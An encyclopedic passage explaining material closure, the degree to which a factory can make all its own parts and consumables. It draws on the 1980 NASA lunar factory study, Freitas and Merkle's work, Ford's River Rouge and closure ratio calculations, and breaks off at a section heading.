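# Material closure of semiconductor, energy and robotics supply chains

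## What does it mean for a machine system to make all its own inputs?

Material closure is the degree to which a group of machines can make everything it consists of and everything it uses up, starting from raw materials. Much of the early work on the idea concerned factories on the Moon, where any part the factory cannot make has to arrive by rocket, but the idea also applies to a steelworks or a chip plant on Earth. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) test for closure by imagining a factory and all its machines taken apart into components such as bolts, bearings, motor windings and circuit boards. If there is even one component that the intact factory could not have made, the factory lacks "parts closure" and cannot fully reproduce itself.

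The test is older than that book. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) printed it in almost the same words in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study. Stevens, in *Parts closure in a kinematic self-replicating programmable constructor*, credits that study with the first clear definition.

Taken literally, the test misses most of what a factory uses up as it runs, such as a machine shop's drill bits, lubricant and cutting fluid or a chemical plant's acids, because little of this would turn up in the heap. Freitas and Gilbreath address this gap by requiring a fully closed factory to prepare its own process chemicals as well as its own metals. A system is therefore fully closed if it can produce everything needed to build and run a copy of itself, given only raw materials and energy from its surroundings.

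Whether a system makes all its own inputs depends on where one draws its boundary. Anything that comes from outside the boundary counts as an outside input, so a bakery that buys flour fails the test. If the boundary also includes the mill and the wheat farm, the flour is made inside it, but the farm's tractor still comes from outside. If the boundary includes a whole industrial economy, the gaps largely disappear, since the world's factories have no supplier except one another. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a plant "makes its own inputs" because they have different boundaries in mind.

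Feedstock here means the raw material, such as lunar soil or ordinary ore, from which the system must draw its elements, though engineers also use the word for half-finished stock such as ingots and sheet metal. A seed is the starting set of machines from which a self-replicating system grows. The NASA study imagined landing a 100-ton seed on the Moon. A vitamin part is one that the system must import because making it is impossible or too costly. The name comes from nutrition. People can reproduce, but they have to get vitamin C from food, while most other vertebrates make their own.

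Vitamin parts are typically light and hard to make. Freitas and Merkle list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Chips are an obvious candidate because, as they quote Friedman observing, producing a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle estimate that such a chipmaking machine weighs roughly 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. At least at first, a lunar factory would do far better to import chips than the equipment to make them.

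A system may import a part because importing is cheaper or because it cannot make the part itself, and the difference matters when shipments stop. A factory that imported bearings only to save money can start making them, at some cost, but one that has no means of making chips can run only until its spares are gone. The usual measure, the closure ratio, is the share of a system's inputs, by mass, that it makes itself. It does not distinguish between these two kinds of import, and a ratio of 99% does not protect a plant if the missing 1% includes all its controllers.

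### Matter, energy and information

Freitas and Merkle divide closure according to what the system has to supply.

Matter closure means the system can work materials in all the ways needed to build itself. A blacksmith can forge new hammers and tongs, but the smithy lacks matter closure if its bellows are leather and it keeps no cattle to supply the leather.

Energy closure means that the system can generate enough energy in the forms it needs. A farmhouse with its own woodland, for example, can have plenty of heat all winter but no electricity to run a refrigerator.

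Information closure means that the system can control every step of the work itself. Even with all the materials and energy it needs, a factory also requires designs, control programs and decisions about what to do when something jams. A lunar plant that made all its own parts but relied on operators on Earth for instructions would have only partial information closure.

As evidence that full closure of matter and energy is possible, Freitas and Merkle cite existing industry, an argument that depends partly on how one counts the people who work in it. For information, they cite computer viruses and artificial-life programs, which copy themselves without help. But a virus copies a file, on a computer that other people built and power. Its spread is little evidence that software can do a different kind of job, such as running a furnace when the ore varies from one load to the next.

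### Every kind of part, enough of them, and in time

Being able to make a part once is not enough for closure. The NASA study therefore distinguished three kinds of closure, which apply to energy and control as much as to solid parts. Qualitative closure means the system can make every kind of part, quantitative closure means it can make enough of each, and throughput closure means it can make them fast enough.

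A parent sewing costumes for a school play can face all three kinds of gap. The sewing machine cannot make shoes, which is a qualitative gap. The parent has enough cloth for twenty costumes but needs thirty, which is a quantitative gap. Even with more cloth, a parent who sews one costume a week would finish only about four before the play, a month away, which is a throughput gap.

A factory's throughput must also cover wear, because machines wear out as they work. Suppose a factory contains 10,000 bearings and wears out 2,000 of them a year. If its bearing line makes only 1,500 a year, the factory will run down even though it can make its own bearings. A line that makes 2,500 a year replaces the worn bearings and leaves 500 for a copy of the factory, which will have its full set in twenty years. Whether that counts as closure depends on the time allowed, so the NASA study included a time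 limit in its throughput question.

Adding a machine to supply a missing input tends to create a need for other inputs. If the factory lacks bearings, its designers can add a grinding machine to make them, but the grinder needs abrasive wheels, the wheels need a kiln, and the kiln needs heat-resistant brick. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a design loop that rechecks the whole system after each addition. It converges only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part. Once the design closes, a further pass removes unneeded capacity. Freitas and Merkle compare the exercise to writing a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains, where every correction to the count changes the letters and therefore the count.

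### Why a closed factory is not a sealed one

A factory with complete closure collects ore and sunlight from its surroundings and disposes of its own slag and waste heat, without anyone delivering gearboxes or chips. Engineers call such a system closed, although it is open in the thermodynamic sense. It has to release heat, because every motor and furnace produces it and the plant would otherwise soon be too hot to run. An early objection by Heer, quoted by Freitas and Gilbreath, was that a thermodynamically isolated system could not replicate without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. That is true, but closure in the engineering sense does not require isolation.

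A machine system that makes all its own inputs is comparable to a hill farm whose household eats only what it grows. The farm buys nothing, but it still depends on rain and sun all year.

Closure also depends on a machine's location, because the surroundings supply its feedstock. Freitas and Gilbreath call closure a relationship between a machine design and the particular material from which the machine must draw its elements. A factory that achieves closure on a rich copper deposit may not achieve it at a site with almost no copper, even if its design stays the same.

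### Ford's River Rouge: a car, a repair and a second factory

Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish production, repair and replication, which people often confuse in claims about self-sufficient industry. Production turns inputs into useful output without changing the machine. Repair restores or replaces parts of the machine without adding machines. In replication, the machine carries out the entire manufacture of a physical copy of itself. Only replication requires closure. A garage, for example, can repair cars for decades with pistons it buys but cannot make.

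The best-known attempt to satisfy the first claim is the River Rouge complex, which Henry Ford developed near Detroit between 1917 and 1928. According to *Ford Rouge Factory Tour* (2025), a history by The Henry Ford museum, his company at one time owned 700,000 acres of forest, iron mines and limestone quarries in the northern United States, coal land in Kentucky, West Virginia and Pennsylvania, and a rubber plantation in Brazil, with its own ore freighters and a regional railroad to connect them. At the Rouge, coke ovens started up in 1919 and the first blast furnace in 1920, followed by a glass plant in 1923 and steel furnaces and rolling mills in 1926. The plant eventually made virtually every component of the Model T, although final assembly stayed at Ford's older Highland Park factory. With the Model A in 1927, the Rouge began turning ore into finished cars on one site.

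Freitas and Merkle credit the Rouge with "nearly 100%" closure in making and assembling car parts. The Henry Ford museum, however, describes total self-sufficiency as an ambition that Ford never completely realized, and reports that the Rouge always had at least 6,000 suppliers. Both statements could be roughly right if most of those suppliers sold things other than car parts. Even then, a plant with 6,000 suppliers was not close to making all its own inputs.

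The Rouge did best on energy. Its power plant, which began running in 1920, supplied all the site's electricity and a third of what Highland Park needed, and sometimes had power left over to sell to the local utility. But making electricity is different from making a power plant, and the same distinction applies to the rest of the complex. The Rouge could have made every part of the Model A, including the steel, glass and rubber, without being able to make its own blast furnaces, rolling mills, presses or conveyors, which totaled 120 miles according to The Henry Ford's *History & Timeline*.

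Ford made some of its own machine tools, the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal parts. The Henry Ford's *Men Working in the Tool & Die Shop, Ford Rouge Plant, 1940* describes a tool-and-die building that opened in 1938, whose staff designed, built and repaired specialized tools and machines for use throughout the plant. This is good evidence that Ford repaired production equipment and could make it, but it falls well short of showing that Ford made all of it. The trade magazine Assembly reports only that Ford designed and built "some production equipment" in-house, and gives the modest example of fixtures and gauges that turned general-purpose machines into specialized ones.

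Ford's earlier practice was similar. The Henry Ford (2020) describes a large milling machine that reached Highland Park in December 1912 and could shape fifteen engine blocks in one batch. An outside maker, Ingersoll, built it. Ford's specialists worked with machine-tool designers to develop such equipment, and the company often had other firms build machines to its requirements. On this evidence, the Rouge nearly met the first claim, met much of the second, and does not support the third. Most of its information closure came from its workers, who numbered 103,000 in 1929.

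### Von Neumann's machine and the question of where parts come from

The early theory of self-replicating machines covered replication but not the production of parts. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann and Burks, 1966) describes a "kinematic" machine, which moves about and handles solid parts. The mathematician John von Neumann had presented it in lectures in 1948 and 1949. The machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose components of about eight kinds, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, organs that weld or cut, and simple logic elements. A memory tape lists the steps. The machine catches a part and tests what it is (a muscle, for instance, contracts when stimulated). In Freitas and Merkle's account, it throws back the wrong parts and joins the right ones until it has built a duplicate. It then copies the tape and gives the copy to the duplicate. Using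 the tape first as instructions and then as data to copy removes the old worry that a machine would have to contain a description of its description, and so on forever. Von Neumann set fuel and energy aside for later, and nobody ever built the machine. He also acknowledged a larger omission. By assuming the parts, he said, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half, because the design does not explain how the muscles and girders are made.

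For a machine of this type, "closure" has a narrower meaning. Stevens, who designed and simulated a part-sorting device for one, defines parts closure as the ability to recognise and classify every part the machine consists of. This is a hard sorting problem, but it does not involve manufacturing the parts.

How impressive a replicating machine is depends on what it starts from. Freitas and Gilbreath give an extreme case, a row of identical industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. When the first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, the neighbour starts up. The first robot has in a sense reproduced, but nearly all the work of making the second was done beforehand.

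Freitas and Gilbreath's plan for developing a real replicating factory removes outside help in stages. First, a robot arm assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy must do the same to show that it has inherited the ability. The robot must then assemble other useful products. Next, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and must make every part itself, including the parts of the new machines that make the parts. In the last stage, it receives only minerals, ores and soil. They expected this stage to be the hardest because the system's own processing plant would have to produce every element, alloy and process chemical.

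## How is closure measured?

Closure is easiest to calculate for that last stage, because a chemist can measure the elements in a soil and an engineer can add up the elements in a machine. Freitas and Zachary (1981) worked out the calculation for the NASA study's lunar factory, but only for chemical elements. The factory must also turn those elements into parts, and how to calculate closure for parts is much less settled.

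### From soil to elements

Suppose a factory has to make 1 kg of product, and a share Oₙ of that product is element n. The feedstock contains a share Iₙ of the same element, and the plant recovers a fraction Eₙ of what is there. Each kilogram of feedstock therefore yields Eₙ × Iₙ kilograms of the element. Dividing the amount the product needs by this yield gives the element's extraction ratio, which is the number of kilograms of feedstock the plant must process per kilogram of product:

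Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

A high ratio can mean that the element is rare in the soil or that the product contains a lot of it.

The ratio for the whole product, R, depends on how the plant processes soil. If it can pass the same soil through successive extraction steps, R is the highest of the individual ratios, because the soil needed for that element also contains enough of all the others. If each batch of soil can yield only one element, the plant needs a fresh batch for each, and R is the sum of the ratios. Freitas and Zachary assume the first arrangement.

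To calculate closure, they then treat R as a choice. The designers decide how much soil the plant will process per kilogram of product and work out how much of each element this supplies. Cₙ is that amount:

- If R is at least Rₙ, the plant has all it needs of the element, so Cₙ = Oₙ.
- If R is less than Rₙ, the plant has only part of what it needs, so Cₙ = Oₙ × (R / Rₙ).

Total closure, C, is the sum of the Cₙ for every element in the product.

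A hypothetical product is 70% iron, 29% aluminium and 1% copper, and a plant recovers 93% of each element from the soil.

| Element | Share of product | Share of soil | Soil needed per kg of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 70% | 10% | 7.5 kg |
| Aluminium | 29% | 8% | 3.9 kg |
| Copper | 1% | 0.001% | 1,075 kg |

With 3.9 kg of soil, the plant has all the aluminium and about half the iron it needs, and closure is 65%. With 7.5 kg, it has all its iron too, and closure reaches 99%. Only copper is then missing. Processing 100 kg raises closure to just 99.1%, and reaching 100% takes about 1,075 kg, or 143 times as much soil as reaching 99%. In Freitas and Zachary's lunar designs, cost similarly rises steeply somewhere above 90% closure.

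They conclude that where imports are possible, it may be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and import the rest. Where imports are not possible, they conclude that designers should choose materials that are plentiful in the soil. In the invented example, replacing the copper wire with the same mass of aluminium would cut the requirement for full closure from 1,075 kg to 7.5 kg, although the motors might need redesigning to fit thicker wire.

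The figures depend on the assumed recovery rate. Freitas and Zachary used 93% for every element "for simplicity", which is optimistic for copper, since it makes up only ten parts per million of the soil. If the plant recovered only half the copper, it would need 2,000 kg of soil. The formula also leaves out any process chemicals the plant loses, unless someone adds them to the product's composition. And a plant that produced only pure metals could score 100%, even if it could not make any of them into a bearing.

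### Whether the parts list ever ends

Designers have to trace each part back to the machines that make it, and then to the parts of those machines. As the previous section stated, this process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part.

Suppose the first design contains N kinds of part, and each kind calls for r new kinds on average. The first round adds rN kinds. Those call for r²N more, the next round adds r³N, and so on. If r is less than 1, the rounds shrink and the total settles at a finite number:

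N + rN + r²N + r³N + … = N / (1 − r)

A list that starts with 1,000 kinds of part grows to 2,000 if r = 0.5, and the tenth round adds only about one. If r = 0.99, the list grows to 100,000, and the tenth round still adds about 900. If r is 1 or more, each round adds at least as many kinds as the one before, so the list never ends.

The total is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. Reducing r from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the list, so a small error in estimating r could make a practical factory look hopeless, or the reverse. The NASA team did not measure r. According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, a rigorous demonstration would require a list of every type and size of part, with the number of each, and proof that the factory could make them all within a year. The team estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for the simplest system,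 and did not attempt it. It argued instead that complicated machines mostly consist of familiar items such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and that the proposed factory could make each of these classes. This makes closure plausible, but it doesn't show that the factory could make every type and size of shaft, for example, on the list.

A constant r is also a simplification. Almost every part is new at first, but later machines are likely to need bolts and motors already on the list, so r should fall as the list grows. Freitas and Gilbreath report an argument by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) that the list is finite. Taking apart every existing machine would yield a finite number of kinds of part. Making them would take a finite number of operations, and so a finite number of machines. The argument is sound, but that set of machines could be as large as the whole industrial economy.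 The NASA study acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient industrial economy could be.

Designers can reduce both N and r by using fewer kinds of materials, parts and manufacturing processes. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Ellery considers this the only way to achieve closure and recommends reducing all three together. If fifty machines use the same type of motor, one production line can supply them all, whereas fifty different motors might need fifty sets of tooling.

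### Filling gaps and removing excess

To close a design under the NASA procedure, designers repeatedly go through a checklist of eleven questions listed by Freitas and Gilbreath. Five trace production back from assembly to mining: whether the system can assemble its machines, assemble their subassemblies, make the parts, extract the materials and mine the minerals. The others concern transport, inspection, storage, repair, computer control and energy. Designers ask each question in three forms, covering kind, quantity and speed, which makes 33 in all.

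If the system cannot make something, or enough of it, the designers add machines. If it is too slow, they allow more time for replication or redesign the machines. Then they start again, because any new machine has to pass the same tests.

Suppose a factory contains a winding machine that makes electric motors. The winding machine has two motors and the rest of the factory has 48, so a copy of the factory needs 50. The factory passes on kind because it can make motors, but it fails on quantity because the winding machine wears out after making 30. The designers therefore add a second winding machine. A copy now needs 52 motors, and the two machines can make 60 before they wear out. If each makes 20 a year, they will need almost sixteen months to make the 52. To meet a one-year deadline, the designers have to improve the winding machines until each can make 26 a year.

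Now suppose that, to solve some other problem, the designers replace 25 single-motor electric carts with a single-motor conveyor. The rest of the factory now needs only 24 motors. One improved winding machine can make those and its own two in a year, so the second machine is unnecessary. Freitas and Gilbreath call such surplus "overclosure", and their procedure includes a second run through the checklist to remove it. Without that run, every generation of the factory would copy a machine it did not need.

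The NASA team considered the procedure workable in theory but cumbersome, and hoped someone would find a more elegant one. The procedure cannot close a design in which r is 1 or more, because each pass then adds at least as many gaps as it fills.

### Mass, kinds of part, money or energy

Designers can express closure as a single ratio once they know what a factory imports, but the ratio depends heavily on what they count. For example, a hypothetical factory might make 960 of the 1,000 kinds of part it uses and import the other 40, mostly chips, sensors and precision bearings.

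| Measure | Whole factory | Imported parts | Closure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 100 tons | 1 ton | 99% |
| Kinds of part | 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| Energy used in manufacture | 4 GWh | 1 GWh | 75% |
| Purchase cost | $50 million | $20 million | 60% |

The same factory can correctly be described as 99% closed or 60% closed, depending on the measure. Measuring by mass gives the highest ratio because the imported parts, like most vitamin parts, are light relative to their price and the energy used to make them.

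Each alternative has a weakness. A count by kinds of part depends on how finely one sorts them. If someone lists another thousand sizes of bolt separately, closure rises to 98% although nothing in the factory has changed. A ratio in money moves with prices. If the price of the imported parts halved, closure by cost would rise from 60% to 75%, though the factory would depend on them just as much. Energy is useful for estimating how much extra power a factory would need to make its imports itself (a separate matter from energy payback time), but it is a poor guide to whether the factory has the skill to make them.

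Measuring closure by mass makes most sense where transport is the main expense. Ellery assumes that delivery to the Moon's surface costs $2 million per kilogram. At that price, delivering the hypothetical factory's one ton of imports would cost $2 billion, a hundred times their purchase price. This reason for using mass as the standard measure doesn't apply to a factory that receives its chips by truck.

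The NASA study also measured the imported share, using what it called the Tukey ratio. Freitas and Gilbreath define it as the mass of outside supplies per unit of time divided by the total mass of inputs needed for replication. A fully closed system has a ratio of zero. For the ratio to make sense, both quantities have to cover the same period, and they should include supplies that the factory uses up. If the invented factory also consumed two tons of imported chemicals while making its copy, its imports would be 3 tons out of 102, and closure by mass would be 97%.

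The closure figure also depends on what counts as an import. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) describes sending light components such as computers and lasers from Earth as "reclassifying inputs". For example, a robot that assembles copies of itself from ten ready-made modules is fully closed if the modules count as feedstock, but has made none of its own parts if they count as imports. Friedman (1996), in *The Space Studies Institute View on Self-Replication*, complained that this question confuses much of the thinking in the field. He wrote that replication is relatively easy for a machine that can find complex subassemblies on a warehouse shelf, but that his institute needed one that could start from minerals.

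A closure figure can be higher if it counts stockpiled parts as available supplies. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes robots that build copies of themselves with 95% to 99% asteroid material and a small share of vitamin parts. The probe carries enough vitamin parts for 3,000 robots, so the design has "100% closure" until they run out, although its closure ratio by mass is 95–99% throughout.

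Partial closure can still be very valuable as long as deliveries continue. Freitas and Merkle give Friedman's formula for the gain, A = 1 / (1 − C), where C is closure by mass. Each imported ton supports 10 tons of new factory at 90% closure, 25 tons at 96%, and 100 tons at 99%. This explains why early space manufacturing researchers were pleased with figures of 90–96%.

### When one gram is missing

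Friedman's formula applies only while someone keeps supplying the missing parts. Without them, a high closure ratio can be almost useless. For example, a factory that makes every part of a 1 kg electric drive except its 1 g control chip is 99.9% closed by mass, but the drive will not run without the chip.

Closure by mass can mislead because it adds up materials that cannot replace one another, so plenty of iron makes up for a lack of copper. Production is limited by whichever input is scarcest relative to what the product needs. In the earlier example, a plant that processed 7.5 kg of soil per kilogram of planned output was 99% closed but had only 0.7% of the copper it needed. If copper deliveries stopped, it could complete only 7 g of product per kilogram planned, leaving about 983 g of iron and aluminium unused.

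*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, makes the same objection to measuring self-sufficiency by mass, with electronics, seals, catalysts and pharmaceutical inputs as its examples of a critical last 1%. It proposes three other quantities:

- how much of each class of product the settlement makes for itself,
- how much it imports from Earth per resident per year, counting everything from reagents and fuel to production machinery,
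- how long it has actually kept going when deliveries stopped.

The first measure would show that the chip was missing if chips had their own class. If they were grouped into a broad class called "electrical equipment", the factory could still look nearly closed.

Designers cannot improve the last measure, how long a system can run without deliveries, by redrawing categories. It also counts spare parts. A factory with 600 spare controllers that loses 200 a year can run for about three years without deliveries, as long as nothing else fails first. Because such an estimate depends on a reliable list of what might fail, the paper recommends limiting claims of autonomy to interruptions that a settlement has actually endured. A successful one-year test would be weak evidence about the tenth year, even though it would be good evidence about the first.

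Repair and replication draw on the same stock of parts. If a factory has 600 spare controllers and a copy of it needs 500, building the copy would leave 100 spares for two factories. Any estimate of how long the stock will last should therefore come with a statement of whether the system is only maintaining itself or also growing.

### Tons of equipment for ounces of chips

None of these measures includes the size of the equipment needed to make an imported part. For chips, Freitas and Merkle reached their ratio of about 35,000 by dividing "several tons" by "several ounces". That is the number of ounces in a metric ton, so the ratio is a rough illustration of scale, not a measurement of a particular machine.

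They also calculate that a machine that makes one chip a minute would take 24 days to make its own mass in chips. The multiplication is correct, since 35,000 minutes is a little over 24 days, but it assumes that each chip weighs one 35,000th as much as the machine, or about an ounce for every ton. A bare silicon chip one centimetre square and three-quarters of a millimetre thick weighs less than 0.2 g. At one such chip a minute, a three-ton machine would need more than thirty years to make its own mass.

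Chips make up only a tiny part of the chipmaking machine, so neither figure is a replication time. The machine consists mostly of things like metal frames, pumps, motors and lenses, so three tons of chips would not be a second machine. If the machine contained three ounces of chips, it could replace those in about eight hours at the same rate, but it could not make any of its other parts.

This also weakens Freitas and Merkle's next comparison. Eric Drexler proposed a molecular manipulator arm of about 4 million atoms that would place a million atoms per second. It could handle its own mass in four seconds, which Freitas and Merkle present as an improvement of six orders of magnitude on the chip machine. But they assume that the arm, which is only a paper design, can make all its own parts. The chip machine performs a single step in an existing industry and makes only one kind of part.

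The mass ratio is more helpful for deciding what to import. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates that the electronics plant in the original lunar seed would weigh 7 tons. If each copy of the factory needed 70 kg of chips (an invented figure), the plant would weigh as much as the chips for a hundred copies. Anyone planning fewer copies would save launch mass by sending chips instead of the plant, even before counting the plant's chemicals and spare parts. Making heavy items such as beams and paving slabs locally would save launch mass after far fewer copies.

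Gerard O'Neill, the physicist who founded the Space Studies Institute, had reached a similar conclusion in 1990. In a passage quoted by Freitas and Merkle, he wrote that 100% self-replication would not be cost-effective, because many of the complex components are light and therefore cheap to send. He wanted to limit self-replication to the heavy, repetitive components.

A single closure ratio is not enough to make that choice, because it does not include the cost of raising closure. According to Freitas and Merkle, a workshop held by NASA and the National Science Foundation in 2000 recommended estimating the producer-to-product ratio, in both cost and mass, and the investment needed at each level of closure. For the invented 100-ton factory, this would mean pricing a bearing line and a chip plant separately. The bearing line might be a modest investment, while the chip plant could be larger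 than the rest of the factory, even if both would add the same half a percentage point to closure by mass.

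## What did the 1980 NASA lunar factory study find?

The NASA study calculated that ordinary lunar soil could supply every chemical element its proposed factory needed. It argued more loosely that the factory could turn those elements into all its own parts. It did not show how the factory would build and test its own electronics, or assemble finished machines without people.

### Why NASA studied a factory that copies itself

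NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, was the main backer inside the agency of the idea of self-copying machines. Large projects on the Moon looked unaffordable if every machine had to come from Earth, and in June 1979 a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, considered whether self-copying machines could make them affordable. Its example, according to Freitas and Merkle, was a plan to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon for power satellites. A 100-ton plant that made only solar cells would need 6,000 years, but if it could also make more plants, the job would take less than 20 years.

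NASA then paid for a ten-week summer study at the University of Santa Clara in California, which took about 10,000 hours of work and cost under $1 million. Its leaders had informally decided to avoid full self-replication because the subject was controversial. In the third week Frosch joined the discussions and insisted that somebody address it. Four participants (Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen) formed their own team to do so. The lunar factory design is therefore mostly the work of four people over about seven weeks, which helps explain why so much of it rests on rough estimates.

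### The 100-ton seed

The team called its design the Lunar Manufacturing Facility (LMF) and chose 100 tons as a trial mass for the seed, partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered very roughly that much to the Moon. Frosch had also used the figure in public. A much smaller seed would have been difficult because some equipment does not shrink well. For example, the main chemical plant has a practical minimum mass of about one ton, and the design needed two plants of 1.25 tons each.

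After landing, the seed's robots put up a temporary solar array and three radio navigation beacons, and level the ground. Five paving robots then use focused sunlight to melt the soil into basalt slabs, which form a platform 120 metres across. Mining robots, which resemble front-end loaders, dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the platform. They return the waste to the pit's inner edge so the pavers can later extend the platform over it.

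On the platform, the chemical processing sector extracts elements from the soil, the fabrication sector makes parts, and the assembly sector joins the parts into machines. A partly buried computer at the centre controls everything. A canopy of solar cells sits three or four metres above the platform. Paving and unpacking take one year. The factory should then make 100 tons of its own machinery a year, enough for one copy of itself.

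Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for a seed with that output:

| Subsystem | Mass (tons) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 kW |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 kW |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380 kW–11 MW |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 kW |
| Assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 | 0.1–20 kW |
| Warehouse | 1 | 10 kW |
| Transport vehicles | 1 | 6 kW |
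| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 | 40 kW |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 kW |
| Solar canopy | 22 | supplies power |
| **Total** | **63–146** | **0.47–11.5 MW** |

The team's estimates of the seed's mass ranged from 63 to 146 tons. Most of that spread came from the chemical plant, which the team sized by scaling other people's paper designs. Because the range includes 100 tons, the team considered the design's feasibility "at least tentatively demonstrated", but warned that the figures were crude. At 100 tons of output a year, a 63-ton seed would copy itself in under eight months and a 146-ton seed in about a year and a half.

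The total also seems to leave out the electronics plant. The fabrication figures come from plants that make ordinary bulk parts, and the study's table lists electronics separately, in brackets, at 3 tons. The study's appendix on fabrication lists 7 tons instead.

The upper power estimate of 11.5 MW has a similar problem. With the Sun overhead, a canopy the size of the platform would receive about 15 MW of sunlight. At 15% efficiency, which the team assumed for its other factory design, the solar cells would deliver about 2.3 MW. That covers the nominal demand of 1.7 MW but falls far short of the upper estimate. The team expected demand to be near the low end because its chemical process runs at low temperatures.

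### Extracting eighteen elements

Industry in the United States uses 84 elements. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, a lunar factory that extracted all of them would need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because it would have to dig through so much soil for the rare ones. The team therefore looked for the shortest workable list of substances. It began with the materials the factory would consist of and added the chemicals needed to produce them. Then it checked whether the factory could produce those chemicals too, and repeated the process until there was nothing new to add. The result was 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 other process chemicals. The list doesn't include copper, so the factory would use aluminium wires insulated with spun basalt thread.

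The main process is leaching with hydrofluoric acid, which turns the soil's minerals into fluorine compounds. Silicon leaves as a gas, silicon tetrafluoride, and the calcium, aluminium, iron, magnesium and titanium stay behind as salts. The plant separates the salts through steps such as precipitation and electrolysis, then uses sodium to reduce them to pure metal. Hydrofluoric acid also attacks ordinary pipes and tanks, so the team suggested using special carbon steels, on which a protective layer of iron fluoride forms, or a lining of wax or plastic.

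This chemistry depends on recycling. *Lunar Demandite*, a later paper on building a spacecraft from lunar resources, lists copper, sodium and the halogens (the group that includes fluorine and chlorine) as the Moon's most notable shortages. The leaching plant needs both sodium and fluorine, but mainly as a working stock that it reuses. The NASA appendix estimates that the soil processed in a year contains 400 kg of fluorine and 12 tons of sodium, while the plant needs about 90 kg of fluorine and no more than 100 kg of sodium. The factory recovers other reagents too. For instance, extracting phosphorus from its ore with sulfuric acid leaves the sulfur in calcium sulfate, which the factory roasts with carbon to release the sulfur for reuse.

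The team also avoided rare catalysts. Factories on Earth generally use a platinum catalyst to make nitric acid. The lunar factory would instead pass nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark, which converts at most 2.5% of the gas.

Hydrogen is the tightest constraint. The appendix uses a trial extraction ratio of 40, so a 100-ton copy of the factory requires 4,000 tons of soil, which contains about 200 kg of hydrogen. Water, ammonia and acids take up 190 kg, leaving 10 kg for leaks and spills. But this budget assumes that the plant recovers all the hydrogen in the soil. At the 93% recovery used in the study's closure calculation, the plant would have only 186 kg, too little even without leaks. Raising the extraction ratio to 45 would provide enough hydrogen, at least in the calculation. The team recognised that a major leak could endanger the factory, and its other options included mining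 soil richer in hydrogen, copying more slowly and importing hydrogen from Earth.

The list has a few smaller gaps. The factory could not make its own chips without very pure boron, which it would produce on electrically heated filaments. The team had not investigated what the filaments would be made from, but thought less than a kilogram would probably be enough. The factory's cutting lasers use helium, which is not one of the 18 elements either, but the soil should yield enough of it.

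### How much soil full closure takes

To calculate closure for elements, the team needed to know what a self-copying factory would be made of. Nobody had designed one in detail, so the team tried three compositions. The first was the mix of 84 elements that US industry consumed in the mid-1970s. The second was a non-fuel version of "demandite", an imaginary molecule that contains each non-renewable material in the proportions people use it. The third was the team's own estimate for the 18-element factory.

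| Composition | Elements | Soil per kg of product, for full closure | Soil for a 100-ton copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tons |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tons |
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tons |

All three compositions pass 90% closure at an extraction ratio between 2 and 14. According to Freitas and Gilbreath's summary, going from 90% to 100% takes 10 to 1,000 times as much soil.

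The reason is that the Moon has plenty of a few elements and almost none of the rest. Oxygen, silicon, iron, calcium, aluminium, magnesium and titanium make up 98% of the soil of the maria, the Moon's dark plains. At 93% recovery, a gram of iron takes 8 grams of this soil. A gram of copper takes 75 kilograms, and a gram of silver takes 24 tons. As in the previous section's copper example, almost all the digging beyond the first few kilograms is for traces of rare metals. (For comparison the team also plotted the human body, which would require 107,527 kg of soil per kilogram.)

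The ratio of 45 is the study's strongest result, but it depends on a design choice. The 18-element factory needs about one sixty-sixth as much soil as the 84-element mix because it omits the rare elements, not because it extracts them any better. If the factory turned out to need one of them, the ratio would rise quickly. With the study's soil data, a 100-ton factory that needed 100 kg of copper, or 0.1% of its mass, would have an extraction ratio of 75. A single kilogram of silver would raise it to 238. The team had no parts list, so it could not check that the factory contained neither metal.

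### Where "90–96% closure" comes from

The figure of 90–96% closure often quoted in connection with this study comes from what Freitas and Gilbreath describe as earlier work on "specific nonreplicating production applications", not from the lunar factory. Freitas and Zachary cite a 1979 report by Edward Bock for the aerospace company General Dynamics, a 1979 MIT study by Rene Miller and David Smith, and a 1980 article by Gerard O'Neill and two colleagues as sources for the figure. The other 4–10% were vitamin parts from Earth, which might include the chips, bearings and instruments already mentioned.

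A plant that makes satellites from lunar metal can reach 96% closure in its products even if it cannot make its own furnaces, much as Ford's River Rouge plant could make cars but not its own rolling mills. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of itself a factory could reproduce.

This figure is also easy to confuse with two others in the same report. One is the 90% closure that all three compositions exceed at low extraction ratios, which covers only elements. The other is the team's suggestion, based on cost, that designers might stop at 90–95% closure and import the rest. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* gives a lower expected closure, no more than 60–90%, for four earlier lunar plant designs that extracted only about half a dozen elements, including O'Neill's from 1976.

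### A million parts

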